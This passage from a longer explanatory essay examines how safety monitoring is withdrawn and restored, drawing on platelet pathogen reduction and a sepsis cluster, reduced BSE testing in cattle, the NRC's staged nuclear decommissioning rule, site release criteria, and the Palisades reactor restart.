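The remaining checks are mostly on the platelets and the process. Staff must confirm before treatment that the bag does not contain too many red cells, and FDA recommends that at least 80 per cent of the platelets survive. Nobody routinely counts the bacteria before or after treatment. This is the main difference from parametric release, where a manufacturer must measure the contamination entering the steriliser in every batch.

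### Sepsis after treatment

In May 2018 a leukaemia patient in California went into septic shock after receiving treated platelets, but recovered. *Sepsis Attributed to Bacterial Contamination of Platelets* reports that the blood bank had treated the unit 13.5 hours after collection and that a second unit from the same donation contained no detectable bacteria. The review *Bacterial Contamination of Platelet Products* describes the series of cases that includes this one as the first in which treated platelets caused sepsis.

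By the end of 2021 investigators had linked seven cases in six states through unusual combinations of bacteria that were closely related genetically. Three of the patients died. Kracalik, Kent and Villa (2023), in *Posttransfusion Sepsis Attributable to Bacterial Contamination in Platelet Collection Set Manufacturing Facility*, set out what each unit had been through:

| Protection used | Cases | Deaths |
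|---|---|---|
| Pathogen reduction | 4 | 2 |
| Culture, negative | 1 | 1 |
| Culture and rapid test, both negative | 2 | 0 |

These numbers are not enough to determine which protection works better, because they cover one cluster, hospitals may have missed cases, and the share of platelets treated changed over the period. In 2021 American hospitals transfused about 843,000 treated units, and two of that year's cases involved treated platelets, a rate of about one case per 420,000 units. Kracalik and colleagues think treatment probably prevented other cases.

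The early explanation was that bacteria had entered the platelets after treatment. In one fatal case, the storage bag had a leak that showed up only under pressure testing. In laboratory tests, the treatment killed more than 99.99999 per cent of each strain from that case, so survivors were unlikely and a later leak seemed to explain the infection. Gammon, Reik and colleagues, in *Acquired platelet storage container leaks and contamination with environmental bacteria*, called such leaks a preventable cause of sepsis. The corresponding author worked for Cerus, which makes the treatment device, so the company had an interest in finding a cause other than its device, although pressure testing did find a leak.

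In December 2021, FDA's *Important Information for Blood Establishments and Transfusion Services Regarding Bacterial Contamination* reported that nobody had identified a common source. FDA's 2022 notice of the same title concluded that contamination appeared to have happened before testing or treatment. All seven units were made with collection sets and solutions from Fenwal, a subsidiary of Fresenius Kabi, and bacteria from its factories were closely related to those in the patients and platelets. The same strains were also found in untreated platelets, which are stored in a different final bag, so a fault in the bag used for treated platelets could not explain all the contamination. The agency continued to accept both strategies but sent the company a warning letter about its environmental controls and sterility, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC ties fatal sepsis cases to Fresenius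 Kabi plant*.

Kracalik and colleagues call the factory the most probable source, which seems right for the cluster as a whole but doesn't explain how the bacteria survived treatment. They may have multiplied beyond what the treatment could kill, but a rough calculation makes that doubtful for the California case. In *Formation of Single-Species and Multispecies Biofilm*, Hapip, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give a doubling time of about 88 minutes at room temperature for *Acinetobacter*, one of the species involved. At that rate, a hundred bacteria could grow to about 59,000 in 13.5 hours. If the treatment leaves at most one in ten million alive, the expected number of survivors is about 0.006. The bag would have had to start with far more bacteria, or the treatment must have worked less well in practice than in the laboratory.

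One possible reason for the difference is biofilm, a protective layer that bacteria can produce when they stick to a surface. Hapip and colleagues showed that strains from two of the cases form biofilm on plastic cut from platelet bags. One species, *Leclercia adecarboxylata*, produced about 12 times as much biofilm material in platelets as in ordinary broth. That species was present in three of the four treated units that caused sepsis and in none of the untreated ones. But the experiment did not test whether treatment fails against these biofilms. In an earlier study with a different device and a different species, about ten times as many bacteria remained after treatment if they had first been attached to a surface.

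Under either explanation, records of whether the lamp and the chemical had worked would have looked normal. Leaks and biofilms both belong in b, although only a leak lets bacteria in after the treatment step, whereas a biofilm may carry them through it.

Routine cultures, the old test, helped investigators explain the outbreak. Between February 2019 and November 2022, they stopped 35 untreated units contaminated with the bacteria investigators were looking for, and 20 of the 29 collected on the Fenwal system belonged to the outbreak clusters. If blood banks had treated every unit and cultured none, investigators would have lost some of their best evidence that the contamination happened before treatment. Surveillance therefore weakens as more banks adopt treatment, unless someone looks for the bacteria elsewhere, but that isn't a reason to withhold treatment.

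### Testing fewer cattle for mad cow disease

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), spread through cattle feed that contained meat-and-bone meal from infected cattle. People who ate infected tissue could develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is fatal. In 1994 the European Union banned mammalian meat-and-bone meal in feed for cattle, sheep and goats. Feed for pigs and poultry could still contaminate cattle feed in shared mills, so in January 2001 the EU extended the ban to nearly all animal protein in feed for all farmed animals.

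The feed ban removed the route by which BSE spread, but some cattle were already infected. BSE takes about five years on average to produce symptoms, and the rapid tests, which use brain tissue from dead animals, detect it only late in that period. The EU therefore began mass testing in 2001, found more than 2,000 cases that year, and relaxed the testing as the number fell. By 2012 there were fewer than 20 cases.

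| From | Healthy cattle slaughtered for food | At-risk cattle, such as those found dead or slaughtered as emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Over 30 months | Over 24 months |
| 2009 | Over 48 months | Over 48 months |
| 2011 | Over 72 months | Over 48 months |
| 2013 | No longer required | Over 48 months |

The later steps applied only to member states that qualified, beginning with the 15 that had joined before 2004. Raising the age limits made sense because, if the ban was working, the remaining infected animals would mostly be those born before it, and they were getting older. The European Food Safety Authority estimated in 2008 that raising the limit to 48 months would miss less than one case a year in those 15 countries.

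The other part of the reasoning was that testing some cattle gives much more information than testing others. Models of BSE surveillance estimate how likely an infected animal is to leave the herd at each age and by each route. The World Organisation for Animal Health long used a points system based on such a model. For cattle aged four to seven, a healthy slaughtered animal earned 0.2 points, one found dead 0.9 and one with clinical signs of BSE 750. By that measure, one animal with clinical signs counted as much as 3,750 healthy ones, so a country could stop most of its testing without losing much information.

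The remaining tests proved useful. Routine testing of cattle that had died on farms detected a case of classical BSE, the type that spreads through feed, in Ireland in 2015 and another in France in 2016. Both cows were born about ten years after the 2001 ban. Inspectors also sample feed for banned protein, but sampling can miss slight contamination or an undeclared store of old feed.

Another form of the disease, atypical BSE, seems to arise spontaneously in older cattle. Feed inspections cannot prevent it, but the feed ban should stop one such animal from infecting others. Slaughterhouses must remove the tissues most likely to carry infection, such as the brain and spinal cord of older cattle, whether or not the animal has been tested. This protects consumers from infections at too early a stage for tests to detect. In 2021 the EU again allowed pig protein in poultry feed and poultry protein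 in pig feed, but kept the ban on feeding either to cattle.

### Where each replacement is blind

| | Sterile medicines | Treated platelets | Cattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test dropped | Sterility test on finished units | Bacterial culture and rapid tests | BSE tests on healthy slaughtered cattle |
| Check on the design | Steriliser readings and load monitors | Limits on what goes into the device, and records of treatment | Feed inspections |
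| Direct search for the hazard that remains | Microbe count before sterilisation | None on treated units, except when a patient falls ill | Tests on at-risk cattle and clinical suspects |
| What could slip through | Unusually resistant spores, or a leaking container | Biofilms, very heavy contamination, or a leaking bag | Contaminated feed that inspectors miss, and spontaneous cases |

The arrangement for platelets is the weakest of the three, because a failure is often discovered only when it harms a patient. Treatment may still be safer than testing, since the tests also missed fatal contamination. But a blood bank that relies on treatment doesn't routinely measure anything that would reveal an unusual number of bacteria in the platelets beforehand.

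Culturing a small sample of treated units would do little to fix this. With two linked cases in 843,000 units, a sample of 10,000 would be expected to include about 0.02 units capable of causing one. The factory is a better place to look, since a collection set contaminated there could go to any blood bank. FDA and CDC analysed 74 environmental samples from the two plants that made the collection sets, which yielded 84 isolates of the relevant kinds of bacteria. The company had sent only a subset of its isolates, so the count doesn't show how common the bacteria were. Medicine makers also look upstream, counting microbes before heat kills them. For BSE, the best place to look is further downstream, among cattle that have died or fallen ill, where infected animals are most likely to be found.

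## Withdrawing requirements in stages during nuclear decommissioning

A nuclear power station that closes for good loses its hazards one at a time. Workers can take the last fuel out of the reactor soon after shutdown, which rules out the worst accidents, but that fuel stays hot for years and may remain on the site for decades. Since 2014 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been working on a rule that would withdraw requirements in four steps as the danger falls. It had not issued the rule by early December 2026, so operators still request relief from requirements separately for each plant.

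### What ends at shutdown and what stays with the fuel

A reactor whose fuel has been removed can no longer have an accident caused by losing its cooling water, or one in which the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction after a fault. Once the operator has certified that the reactor has shut down permanently and the fuel is out, the licence no longer permits anyone to run it or put fuel back, although Palisades in Michigan has returned to operating status after such a certification.

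The used fuel goes into a pool, where circulating water carries away the heat of radioactive decay. *Regulatory Improvements for Production and Utilization Facilities Transitioning to Decommissioning*, the NRC staff's draft of the final rule, identifies only one accident that, a few months after shutdown, could still call for protecting the public beyond the site. If the pool lost most of its water, the fuel could heat up until its zirconium cladding caught fire and released radioactive material. The NRC considers this highly unlikely and attributes most of the remaining risk to large earthquakes and to crane accidents that drop a cask, the heavy container in which workers move fuel.

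Some hazards disappear without any engineering. Radioactive iodine decays quickly, so about a year after the reactor shuts down, people near the plant no longer need potassium iodide tablets to protect their thyroids. Contaminated pipes, concrete and liquid waste remain hazardous to the people dismantling the plant, but they cannot generate new radioactivity.

### The four levels

The draft rule reduces requirements for emergency planning, security and insurance in steps, each tied to a change in the state of the fuel. Operators change their technical specifications separately, by applying to amend the licence, and the criteria in 10 CFR 50.36 determine which specifications must stay.

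| Level | Emergency planning | Security | Staff | Technical specifications and equipment checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All fuel out of the reactor vessel | Offsite plans continue, for fewer kinds of accident | Preventing core damage is no longer a goal; cybersecurity rules still apply | Certified fuel handlers replace licensed reactor operators | Reactor limits and tests can go; those for the pool stay |
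| 2. Fuel too cool to ignite within 10 hours of losing all its water | Onsite plan only | Cybersecurity rules end; guards still protect the pool | Enough people to store the fuel safely | Pool limits and instruments stay |
| 3. All fuel in dry storage | Plan for the dry store only | The operator may switch to the rules for storage sites | No pool to run | Pool checks end; cask checks continue |
| 4. All fuel off the site | None | No fuel left to guard | Dismantling and radiation protection crews | Radiation surveys of the site continue |

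At Level 1 the sirens, the 10-mile emergency planning zone and the joint exercises with local authorities all stay, because fuel recently removed from the reactor could ignite quickly if the pool drained. Water level in the reactor vessel, core temperature and radiation in the containment are no longer meaningful, so the operator can delete them as emergency triggers and rely on the level and temperature of the pool. Before removing an instrument from the emergency plan, the operator must establish through the plant's formal change procedure that it is no longer needed.

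Operators also stop updating their evacuation time estimates. A new estimate can take several months to prepare, and no one may use it for another 180 days. By then the plant would probably have reached Level 2, so the estimate would come too late to be useful.

Most of the withdrawal happens at Level 2. The emergency zones, sirens, annual leaflets to residents and offsite exercises end, and so do the operator's dedicated teams for measuring radiation outside the site. The two most serious of the four emergency classes no longer apply. The time allowed to declare an emergency once instruments indicate one rises from 15 minutes to 60, as does the time allowed after that to notify state and local authorities. Required insurance falls to $100 million for damage offsite and $50 million onsite. The operator must still hold an onsite exercise every two years and let state and local governments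 join if they ask. If another reactor on the same site or next door is still running, the offsite exercises continue until that reactor reaches Level 2.

At Level 3, the fuel is in dry storage and no longer needs water for cooling. It sits in sealed casks cooled by natural air circulation, so a power cut doesn't stop the cooling, although staff usually have to check that nothing is blocking the vents. The plant no longer has to review its emergency programme periodically, as it did every 12 months while operating and every 24 months at Level 2.

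The emergency plan can end at Level 4, but the hazard has moved with the fuel to another site, which needs its own protection. The United States has no permanent repository, so many owners cannot move their fuel off site. They can still clean up the rest of the land and reduce the licence to cover only the dry store.

### The 10-hour calculation

To find when a plant reaches Level 2, NRC staff imagined that the pool loses all its water at once and that no heat escapes from the fuel. Engineers call this adiabatic heating. The time to ignition is then

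t = C × (T₁ − T₀) / P

where C is the heat needed to warm a fuel assembly and its share of the storage rack by one degree, T₀ the starting temperature, T₁ the ignition temperature and P the decay heat. The NRC uses 900°C for T₁, the point at which it expects burning cladding to begin releasing radioactive material.

Suppose C is 250 kilojoules per degree and the fuel's starting temperature, T₀, is 30°C. Heating it by 870 degrees takes 217,500 kilojoules. Spread over 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, that is about 6 kilowatts. An assembly that gives off more than this would ignite in under 10 hours, and one that gives off 3 kilowatts would take about 20 hours. The values of C and T₀ are only illustrative. Waiting works because the heat output, P, falls every month while the other terms stay the same, so the fuel would take longer to ignite.

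The NRC calculated a wait, based on the hottest assembly in the pool, of 10 months after shutdown for boiling-water reactors and 16 months for pressurised-water reactors. An operator can move sooner if the NRC approves a calculation for that particular plant.

Real fuel would lose some heat to its surroundings, so the assumption of no heat loss builds in a margin. The draft rule uses part of that margin, because it would apply the waiting times to fuel with a burnup (the energy already extracted from it) of up to 72 gigawatt-days per tonne, while the calculation assumed 60. Above 72, or if the cladding is not zirconium, the operator must justify a different period. This condition forces someone to look at the calculation again when the fuel changes, which nobody required for Ariane 5's guidance software when the rocket changed.

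The 10-hour figure is a judgement about how much time people need. The NRC had already used it in 1982, when the agency decided that a new reactor could run at up to 5 per cent power before anyone had reviewed the offsite emergency plans. For decommissioning, NRC staff studied how long workers would take to respond to a draining pool. Plants must already have portable pumps that can add at least 500 gallons of water a minute or spray at least 200, and industry guidance calls for setting them up within two hours if the hottest fuel is not spread around the pool. The staff also calculated that, after ignition, doses offsite would take several more hours to exceed the federal guidelines for protecting the public.

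Under the relaxed deadlines, an operator could take an hour to declare an emergency and another hour to report it, leaving local officials eight of the 10 hours before ignition. That may be plenty, but the operator no longer has to maintain the evacuation estimate that would help officials judge whether it is.

By the test used earlier for physical plant, the hazard at Level 2 is controlled but not eliminated, because the fuel could still burn if the pool drained and nobody responded. It therefore makes sense to keep the pool instruments and the onsite plan. Dropping the offsite plan is justified only if 10 hours is long enough to refill the pool or, if that fails, to organise an evacuation without the plan.

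### Exemptions or a standing rule

Without the new rule, many requirements written for operating reactors still apply to closed ones, so owners ask the NRC for exemptions and licence amendments, which it reviews case by case. An owner supports a request on emergency planning with a 10-hour calculation and an analysis of the remaining accidents.

Under the draft rule, the operator would instead wait 10 or 16 months, write an emergency plan that met the standards for the next level, and send it to the NRC at least 60 days before using it. The NRC could inspect the plan but would not have to approve it, and nobody would have a right to a hearing on the change. Moving to the next level would be optional.

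Writing the rule also exposed a gap that individual exemptions might not have fixed. Plants with the newer combined licence could drop their cybersecurity plans at shutdown, while the fuel was still at its hottest. *Regulatory Improvements for Production and Utilization Facilities Transitioning to Decommissioning* (Furstenau, 2024), the paper that sent the draft to the Commission, proposed making them keep the plans until Level 2. Otherwise, during the months when a fire could start fastest, an attacker could disable the computers that guards and emergency staff rely on.

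The financial case for the change is modest. NRC's *Regulatory Improvements for Production and Utilization Facilities Transitioning to Decommissioning* (2022), the version published for comment, estimated a net saving of $17.9 million at a discount rate of 7 per cent. The estimate fell to $4.57 million at the same rate in the draft final text. Predictability is a better argument, because twelve reactors closed between 2013 and 2021, four of them in 2013 without much notice, and their owners repeatedly filed similar requests.

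A mistake in a standing rule affects every plant that relies on it. If the generic calculation overlooked something about a type of fuel or rack, all those plants would drop their offsite plans too early, whereas a reviewer working through separate applications might notice the problem at the second or third. The draft partly addresses this by requiring individual approval for unusual fuel and for shorter waits.

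### Objections to ending offsite plans at Level 2

The proposal drew 2,360 submissions, most of them copies of two form letters. NRC's *Responses to Public Comments for the Final Rule* shows that the main dispute was over the period between Levels 2 and 3, when the fuel has cooled for about a year but is still in the pool. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the California Energy Commission, New York's attorney general and a group that included Senator Markey all wanted formal offsite radiological planning to continue until the fuel was in dry storage.

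The NRC would rely instead on "all-hazards" plans, which local governments use for floods, fires and chemical spills. FEMA objected that radiological accidents pose distinct problems. The NRC replied that emergency plans are meant to reduce doses across a range of accidents, not to prevent every dose in the worst one. It added that local governments use their all-hazards plans in real emergencies almost every day. Cape Downwinders, a citizens' group, feared panic and a disorderly evacuation. In response, the NRC cited a study of American evacuations, which found that evacuations of more than 1,000 people happened more than three times a month and generally went well, even under officials with little experience.

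That is good evidence that local officials can evacuate people, but weaker evidence that they would know whom to evacuate, since nobody can see or smell radiation. An association of state radiation officials asked that offsite agencies be able to measure radiation themselves instead of depending on the operator's measurements. The NRC answered that it would no longer need FEMA's assessment of offsite plans for its licensing decisions, which doesn't settle who would take the measurements.

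FEMA also offered a compromise. It accepted that the full 10-mile zone might be unnecessary, but suggested adding a radiological annex to the all-hazards plan to keep some capabilities, such as independent dose assessment and public alerts. The NRC agreed that communities could write such an annex but said it had no technical basis for requiring one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that keeping the zone would divert resources from more important work. That objection is weak against FEMA's compromise, because an annex would cost much less than the zone.

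Residents and towns raised concerns about funding. Plymouth, Massachusetts, home of the closed Pilgrim plant, wanted operators to pay to equip and train local responders. The NRC replied that it had never required operators of any reactor to fund local planning, and that existing payments had been negotiated. But a town will probably have less bargaining power once the operator no longer needs an offsite plan.

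Pilgrim Watch, a local group, cited studies in which a pool fire contaminated an area four times the size of Massachusetts. The NRC emphasised how improbable such a fire is. Both points can be true, because the first concerns the loss L in the break-even rule for keeping a monitor and the second concerns the probability p. The decision also depends on how much more harm a formal plan would prevent than an improvised response. In a 2001 study, the NRC judged that benefit marginal if the accident developed slowly enough. The critics' best reply is that an earthquake big enough to drain the pool might also block roads and cut telephone lines, so responders could do less than usual in 10 hours.

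The commissioners were divided too, and approved the proposal by two votes to one in November 2021. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Approves Publication of Proposed Nuclear Reactor Transitioning to Decommissioning Rule* (2021) reports that Chairman Hanson and Commissioner Wright agreed with the staff that requirements could be reduced once the fuel could no longer ignite within 10 hours. Jeff Baran had voted in 2014 to begin work on the rule, as he recalled in *Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-18-0055* (2021), but he voted against the result. *'Laissez-faire' Decommissioning Rule Weakens Agency, NRC Commissioner Says* (Weiss, 2021) reports his view that it "misses the mark" and gives the industry too much of the power that belongs to the NRC and the public.

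One example is the report in which an owner sets out the plan, schedule and cost of decommissioning. Under the draft, the NRC would still review this report without approving it, because the staff saw no sign that approval would improve safety. This reasoning addresses the safety part of Baran's complaint but not the part about who gets a say.

### Where the rule stands

The NRC once expected to finish its decommissioning rule as early as 2019, according to RadWaste Monitor. It proposed the rule in March 2022, and the staff sent the draft final text to the commissioners on 31 January 2024. On 11 June 2026 the Commission let the staff withdraw that draft. Safford (2026) explains in *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-24-0011* that the rewriting of NRC regulations under Executive Order 14300 was likely to affect the rule. The staff must submit a new draft within six months of finishing that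 work and explain any departure from the original intent.

The 2026 rulemakings overlap with the decommissioning rule but have not so far replaced it:

- A reactor licensing proposal issued on 1 July would, according to NRC, make performance-based emergency planning available to all types of reactor. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the chairman expected the Commission to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.
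- A separate proposal would revise security rules for reactors and spent-fuel stores, with what NRC describes as a shift from prescriptive to performance-based requirements.
- A proposal from September concerns deadlines. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule for decommissioning timelines, groundwater protection* (2026) reports that owners would still have to finish decommissioning within 60 years, but could get an extension more easily.
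- A rule on contested hearings is already final. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes it as one step in the wider revision.

The descriptions of these rules do not mention the four levels, and the June memorandum still calls for a separate decommissioning rule. The six months have not begun because the main licensing package is unfinished.

Meanwhile, the old route has become easier. National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* reports that many exemptions from emergency planning and security rules have no longer needed an environmental assessment since 29 April 2026. Owners therefore get some of the speed that the standing rule was meant to provide, but not its common standards.

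### When a criticality alarm can go

A criticality alarm can warn people nearby to leave before later bursts of radiation from an accidental chain reaction, but it cannot prevent the first. US rules require an alarm where a licensee holds more than a set amount of fissile material, such as 700 grams of uranium-235 or 450 grams of plutonium. The limits are halved if graphite, heavy water or beryllium could be present in bulk, because these materials make a chain reaction easier.

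The simplest reason to remove the alarm is that the site's inventory has fallen below the limit. This is easy to show when fuel leaves in numbered assemblies. At a fuel factory or a reprocessing plant, however, unrecorded uranium or plutonium may have built up inside pipes and ducts. Dismantling can shake it loose and collect it in one place, so the alarm should stay until someone has measured those deposits.

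Above the limit, power reactors and dry stores can use the exceptions described earlier, and other licensees can ask for an exemption for good cause. Under ANSI/ANS-8.3, the American national standard on these alarms, operators are to start with whether an alarm would reduce the total risk to workers. They are also to consider the harm from false alarms, because an unnecessary evacuation can injure people or interrupt a delicate job. These considerations are much the same as those in the comparison of R_D and R_C for reactor tests. The standard calls for an alarm where people could receive an excessive dose, defined as 12 rads or more.

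Britain relies less on fixed quantities. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a warning system wherever there is a significant amount of fissile material, unless the operator's safety case justifies leaving it out. The case can argue that a chain reaction is not credible, or that shielding and distance would keep doses low. Removing a system counts as a modification to the plant, so the operator also has to assess the removal under the site licence before starting work. This approach allows for unusual buildings but depends more on the quality of each argument. An inspector can check a 700-gram threshold against a ledger, but to confirm that a chain reaction is not credible, they have to consider every way the material could come together.

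### Proving that the site is clean

To end the licence, the owner of an American plant submits a plan describing the contamination, the remaining clean-up, the final radiation survey and any limits on future use. The NRC must approve the plan, and the public can request a hearing. Before the site can be released for unrestricted use, radioactivity left by the plant must not give a typical member of the most exposed group a dose of more than 25 millirem (0.25 millisieverts) a year, and the owner must reduce the radioactivity further where that is reasonable.

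Surveyors cannot measure a future resident's dose, so they convert the dose limit into a concentration in soil or on a surface. Four federal agencies wrote MARSSIM, the standard manual for the survey. Surveyors following it divide a site by how likely each part is to be contaminated. In the areas most likely to exceed the limit, they scan the whole surface for hot spots and also take samples.

The manual normally assumes that an area is contaminated above the limit and requires evidence from samples to disprove this. One method, the sign test, counts how many samples fall below the limit. If the true median were exactly at the limit, each sample would be as likely to fall above it as below. With 14 samples, 10 or more would then fall below by chance about 9 per cent of the time, and 11 or more about 3 per cent. To keep the risk of wrongly passing the area to no more than 5 per cent, the owner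 therefore needs at least 11 samples below the limit.

The starting assumption matters most when there is little data. Surveyors usually assume that an area is contaminated until the samples prove otherwise. With only four samples the area cannot pass, because a contaminated area would still produce four low readings one time in 16, which is too often to rule out contamination. This gives the owner a reason to take more samples. If surveyors instead assumed that the area was clean, four samples could never fail it, even if all four were over the limit, so the owner would benefit from taking fewer.

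The same presumption would suit other decisions to retire a monitor. It does not solve the problem Sweden had with the fox tapeworm, because a median can miss a small, intense patch between sampling points. The separate scan is meant to find these hot spots, but it works less well for radioactive materials that emit little gamma radiation, or for anything buried.

If the owner cannot clean the site to this standard at reasonable cost, the NRC can release it with restrictions, such as a ban on housing or wells. The dose must stay below 25 millirem a year while the restrictions work, and normally below 100 if they fail. In exceptional cases the limit of 100 can rise to 500, provided a government body or other third party checks the site at least every five years, with money set aside to pay for it. These checks cover the fences, deeds and barriers as much as the radiation, so they are design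 checks in the sense used earlier. After either kind of release, the NRC will order more cleaning only if new information shows that the site did not meet the criteria and poses a significant threat.

### International standards and British delicensing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires the operator to show that the site has reached the end state set out in the decommissioning plan, and the regulator to verify this before ending the authorisation. If the site can be used only with restrictions, controls and monitoring have to continue. IAEA guidance from 2006 recommends limiting the radiation dose from a released site to 0.3 millisieverts a year, close to the American limit, and to no more than 1 millisievert a year if restrictions fail.

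Britain long applied a much stricter test than the United States. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, an operator stayed responsible until the regulator was satisfied that nothing on the site posed any danger from ionising radiation. In 2005 the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear sites, interpreted "no danger" as an added risk of death below one in a million a year. At the usual estimate of a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, that risk corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a tenth of the American limit.

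Meeting such a strict test can itself cause harm. An operator may have to dig up lightly contaminated soil and concrete, expose workers to dust and machinery, and send thousands of lorries through nearby villages to a disposal site. Leaving the material in the ground might be safer overall, but the land would then have stayed under a nuclear licence designed for much greater hazards.

The Energy Act 2023 lets a site leave nuclear licensing earlier, once it meets internationally agreed criteria for ending the special liability rules that apply to nuclear installations. The environmental regulators continue to control the remaining radioactive waste through permits, and HSE takes over regulating workplace safety from ONR. Groundwater monitoring, for example, can continue for as long as the permit requires after the nuclear licence has ended.

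The American levels reduce what one regulator requires, while the British change also moves the remaining work to other regulators. This transfer suits a site that has some contaminated rubble underground but no fuel left to guard or cool. However, knowledge can be lost in the handover. Without the old survey maps, the list of what the operator left in the ground and the assumptions behind the dose estimates, the environmental regulator's staff will not know where to put the boreholes.

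## Detecting the hazard's return and restoring the monitoring

Before switching a monitor off, an operator should choose the triggers for switching it back on, give someone the authority to act on them, keep the necessary records, equipment and skills, and leave some check in place that would detect the hazard's return. The Palisades reactor in Michigan shows what this involves, because its owner had to restore almost everything it had been allowed to drop.

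### What to settle first

A reinstatement trigger is an event or reading, fixed in advance, that brings retired monitoring back. The bottling works that replaced its toxic gas with vitamin C might use these:

| Trigger | Who acts | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Someone orders sulphur dioxide or reopens the old gas line | The storeman, who refuses the cylinders | The gas detector and monthly leak checks, before anyone connects a cylinder |
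| A drum fails the label check | The storeman | A test of the contents of every drum until the supplier explains the mistake |
| A worker in the shed has trouble breathing | The nurse | Breathing tests for everyone who works there |

The first trigger is the most useful because it fires before the hazard returns. The last is worth having, but someone may already be ill by the time it fires.

Whether a periodic check is frequent enough depends on how fast the hazard does harm. Let I be the time between checks, R the time it takes to restore the monitoring, and H the time from the hazard's return to the first serious harm. In the worst case the hazard returns just after a check, so the operator needs

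I + R < H

The storeman inspects the capped gas line once a year, and a new detector takes a week to arrive. A leaking cylinder could hurt someone on its first day, so even a weekly inspection would be too slow, and the works has to prevent the gas from returning at all. Corrosion may take several years to cause harm, so an annual check may be enough.

The person who restores the monitoring should not need permission from whoever pays for it. A false alarm at the bottling works leads to a few weeks of unnecessary testing, which does much less harm than a missed leak. Approval from someone more senior makes sense only when restoring the old measure is itself risky, as it was with the polio vaccine described below.

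### How Palisades closed and reopened

Palisades is a single 805-megawatt reactor with a licence that runs until March 2031. Its owner, Entergy, shut it down on 20 May 2022, moved the last fuel to the pool on 10 June and later that month handed the plant over to Holtec for dismantling.

People were already discussing a restart. The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New "Nuclear Golden Age"?* reports that a Department of Energy official suggested one to Holtec in March 2022, and that Holtec applied for federal subsidies about a week after buying the plant. On 11 July, Holtec asked the NRC to release it from much of its emergency planning, including the formal offsite plans. Its 10-hour calculation for the fuel pool gave a waiting period of 12 months after shutdown.

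The NRC granted the exemption on 22 December 2023, eight days after Holtec had applied to restore the technical specifications for an operating reactor. The two requests were compatible because *Exemption from Certain Emergency Planning Requirements and Related Safety Evaluation* (2023) included a condition that the relief would end if the certifications that the reactor had closed permanently and held no fuel ceased to apply. This trigger is well chosen because nobody has to interpret a reading, and the operator must withdraw the certifications before it may load fuel.

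No rule set out how to reopen a closed reactor, so the NRC used its existing powers to grant exemptions and amend licences. It also set up a panel to oversee the work and wrote inspection guidance for restarts. Nguyen and Poole, in *Reactor Restart Process Overview*, explain that an operator goes back to the documents it last used when the plant was operating, with minimal updates. This is much easier than writing a new safety case, but it requires someone to have kept the old documents and a record of every change to the plant since.

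On 24 July 2025 the NRC approved restoring Palisades' technical specifications, emergency plan, emergency action levels and security plan, along with its programmes for quality assurance, maintenance and in-service inspections. The changes took effect on 25 August. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades re-enters operational status*, the emergency team had completed a graded exercise with state and local partners the month before.

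The NRC also rescinded six exemptions, because it had granted them on the basis that the plant was being decommissioned. NRC's *Palisades Energy, LLC, Palisades Nuclear Plant* lists their subjects:

- emergency planning
- insurance for damage on the site
- liability insurance for damage off the site
- record keeping
- the use of decommissioning money to manage spent fuel
- the authority of certified fuel handlers in severe weather

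Holtec named four of these in its restart request and added the two on insurance in October 2024. An operator should keep a running list of everything that depends on a plant being closed, since some of it, like insurance, has little to do with the reactor itself.

Skills were fairly easy to restore. Holtec restarted operator training early, and many former staff returned, according to the *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025) by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. But the plant had been closed for only three years, and its owner had been interested in a restart for nearly all of that time. A plant closed for 15 years would have fewer former staff to bring back.

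### The cracked steam generator tubes

The equipment was in worse condition than the paperwork. Palisades has two steam generators, each with 8,219 metal tubes whose walls are about a millimetre thick. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through the tubes and boils the clean water around them, so a burst tube would let radioactive water escape from the reactor's cooling system. Inspectors look for cracks by passing a probe through each tube to induce electric currents in the metal.

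The last inspection before closure, in 2020, found 56 crack-like flaws, and the restart inspection found 1,427. Most were where the tubes pass through their supports, where the count rose from 4 to 1,213.

NRC's *Summary of Second Conference Call Regarding Steam Generator Tube Inspections* (2025) gives a total of 1,466 flaws of all kinds in 1,039 tubes. News reports often say that about 1,400 tubes needed repair, but that figure appears to be a count of flaws.

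The technical specifications allowed only one remedy for a defective tube: plugging it at both ends and no longer using it. Plugging every tube with cracks at its supports would have taken one generator past its 15 per cent design limit for plugging. Holtec therefore asked the NRC for permission to line damaged tubes with metal sleeves, and the NRC granted it in October 2025. Workers put nearly 3,000 sleeves into 732 tubes and plugged another 283 tubes because of the inspection results. About 900 of the sleeves covered known flaws. Workers placed the rest above them as a precaution, because a sleeve blocks access to the tube beyond it. Engineers pressure-tested 23 of the worst spots, and none leaked or burst.

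### Whether lapsed upkeep caused the cracks

A steam generator that is out of use but may be needed again should normally be kept in "wet layup", filled with treated water to limit corrosion. NRC's *Summary of Conference Call Regarding Steam Generator Tube Inspections* (2024) records that the site did this only after deciding to attempt a restart. In September 2025 the NRC's Advisory Committee wrote that control of layup conditions had "lapsed" and that this, together with deferred maintenance, "may have increased" the cracking.

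The NRC's own staff had earlier been unable to rule out a contribution from the shutdown, but by December they thought that most of the damage probably predated it. At a meeting transcribed in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2025), they gave two main reasons for thinking that the cracks had formed while the reactor was running. About six in ten of the cracks at the supports were at the lowest two levels on the hot side, although the thickest deposits were higher up, which suggests that heat was a cause. Analysts also rechecked data from earlier inspections and found faint signals at the same places, with fewer the further back they looked.

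The staff did identify an older lapse in maintenance. A chemical cleaning of the generators was recommended in about 2008 or 2009 but not done until October 2025, when it removed 80 to 90 pounds of copper from each generator. Copper promotes this kind of cracking. Paul Klein of the NRC guessed that an earlier cleaning would probably have prevented the problem.

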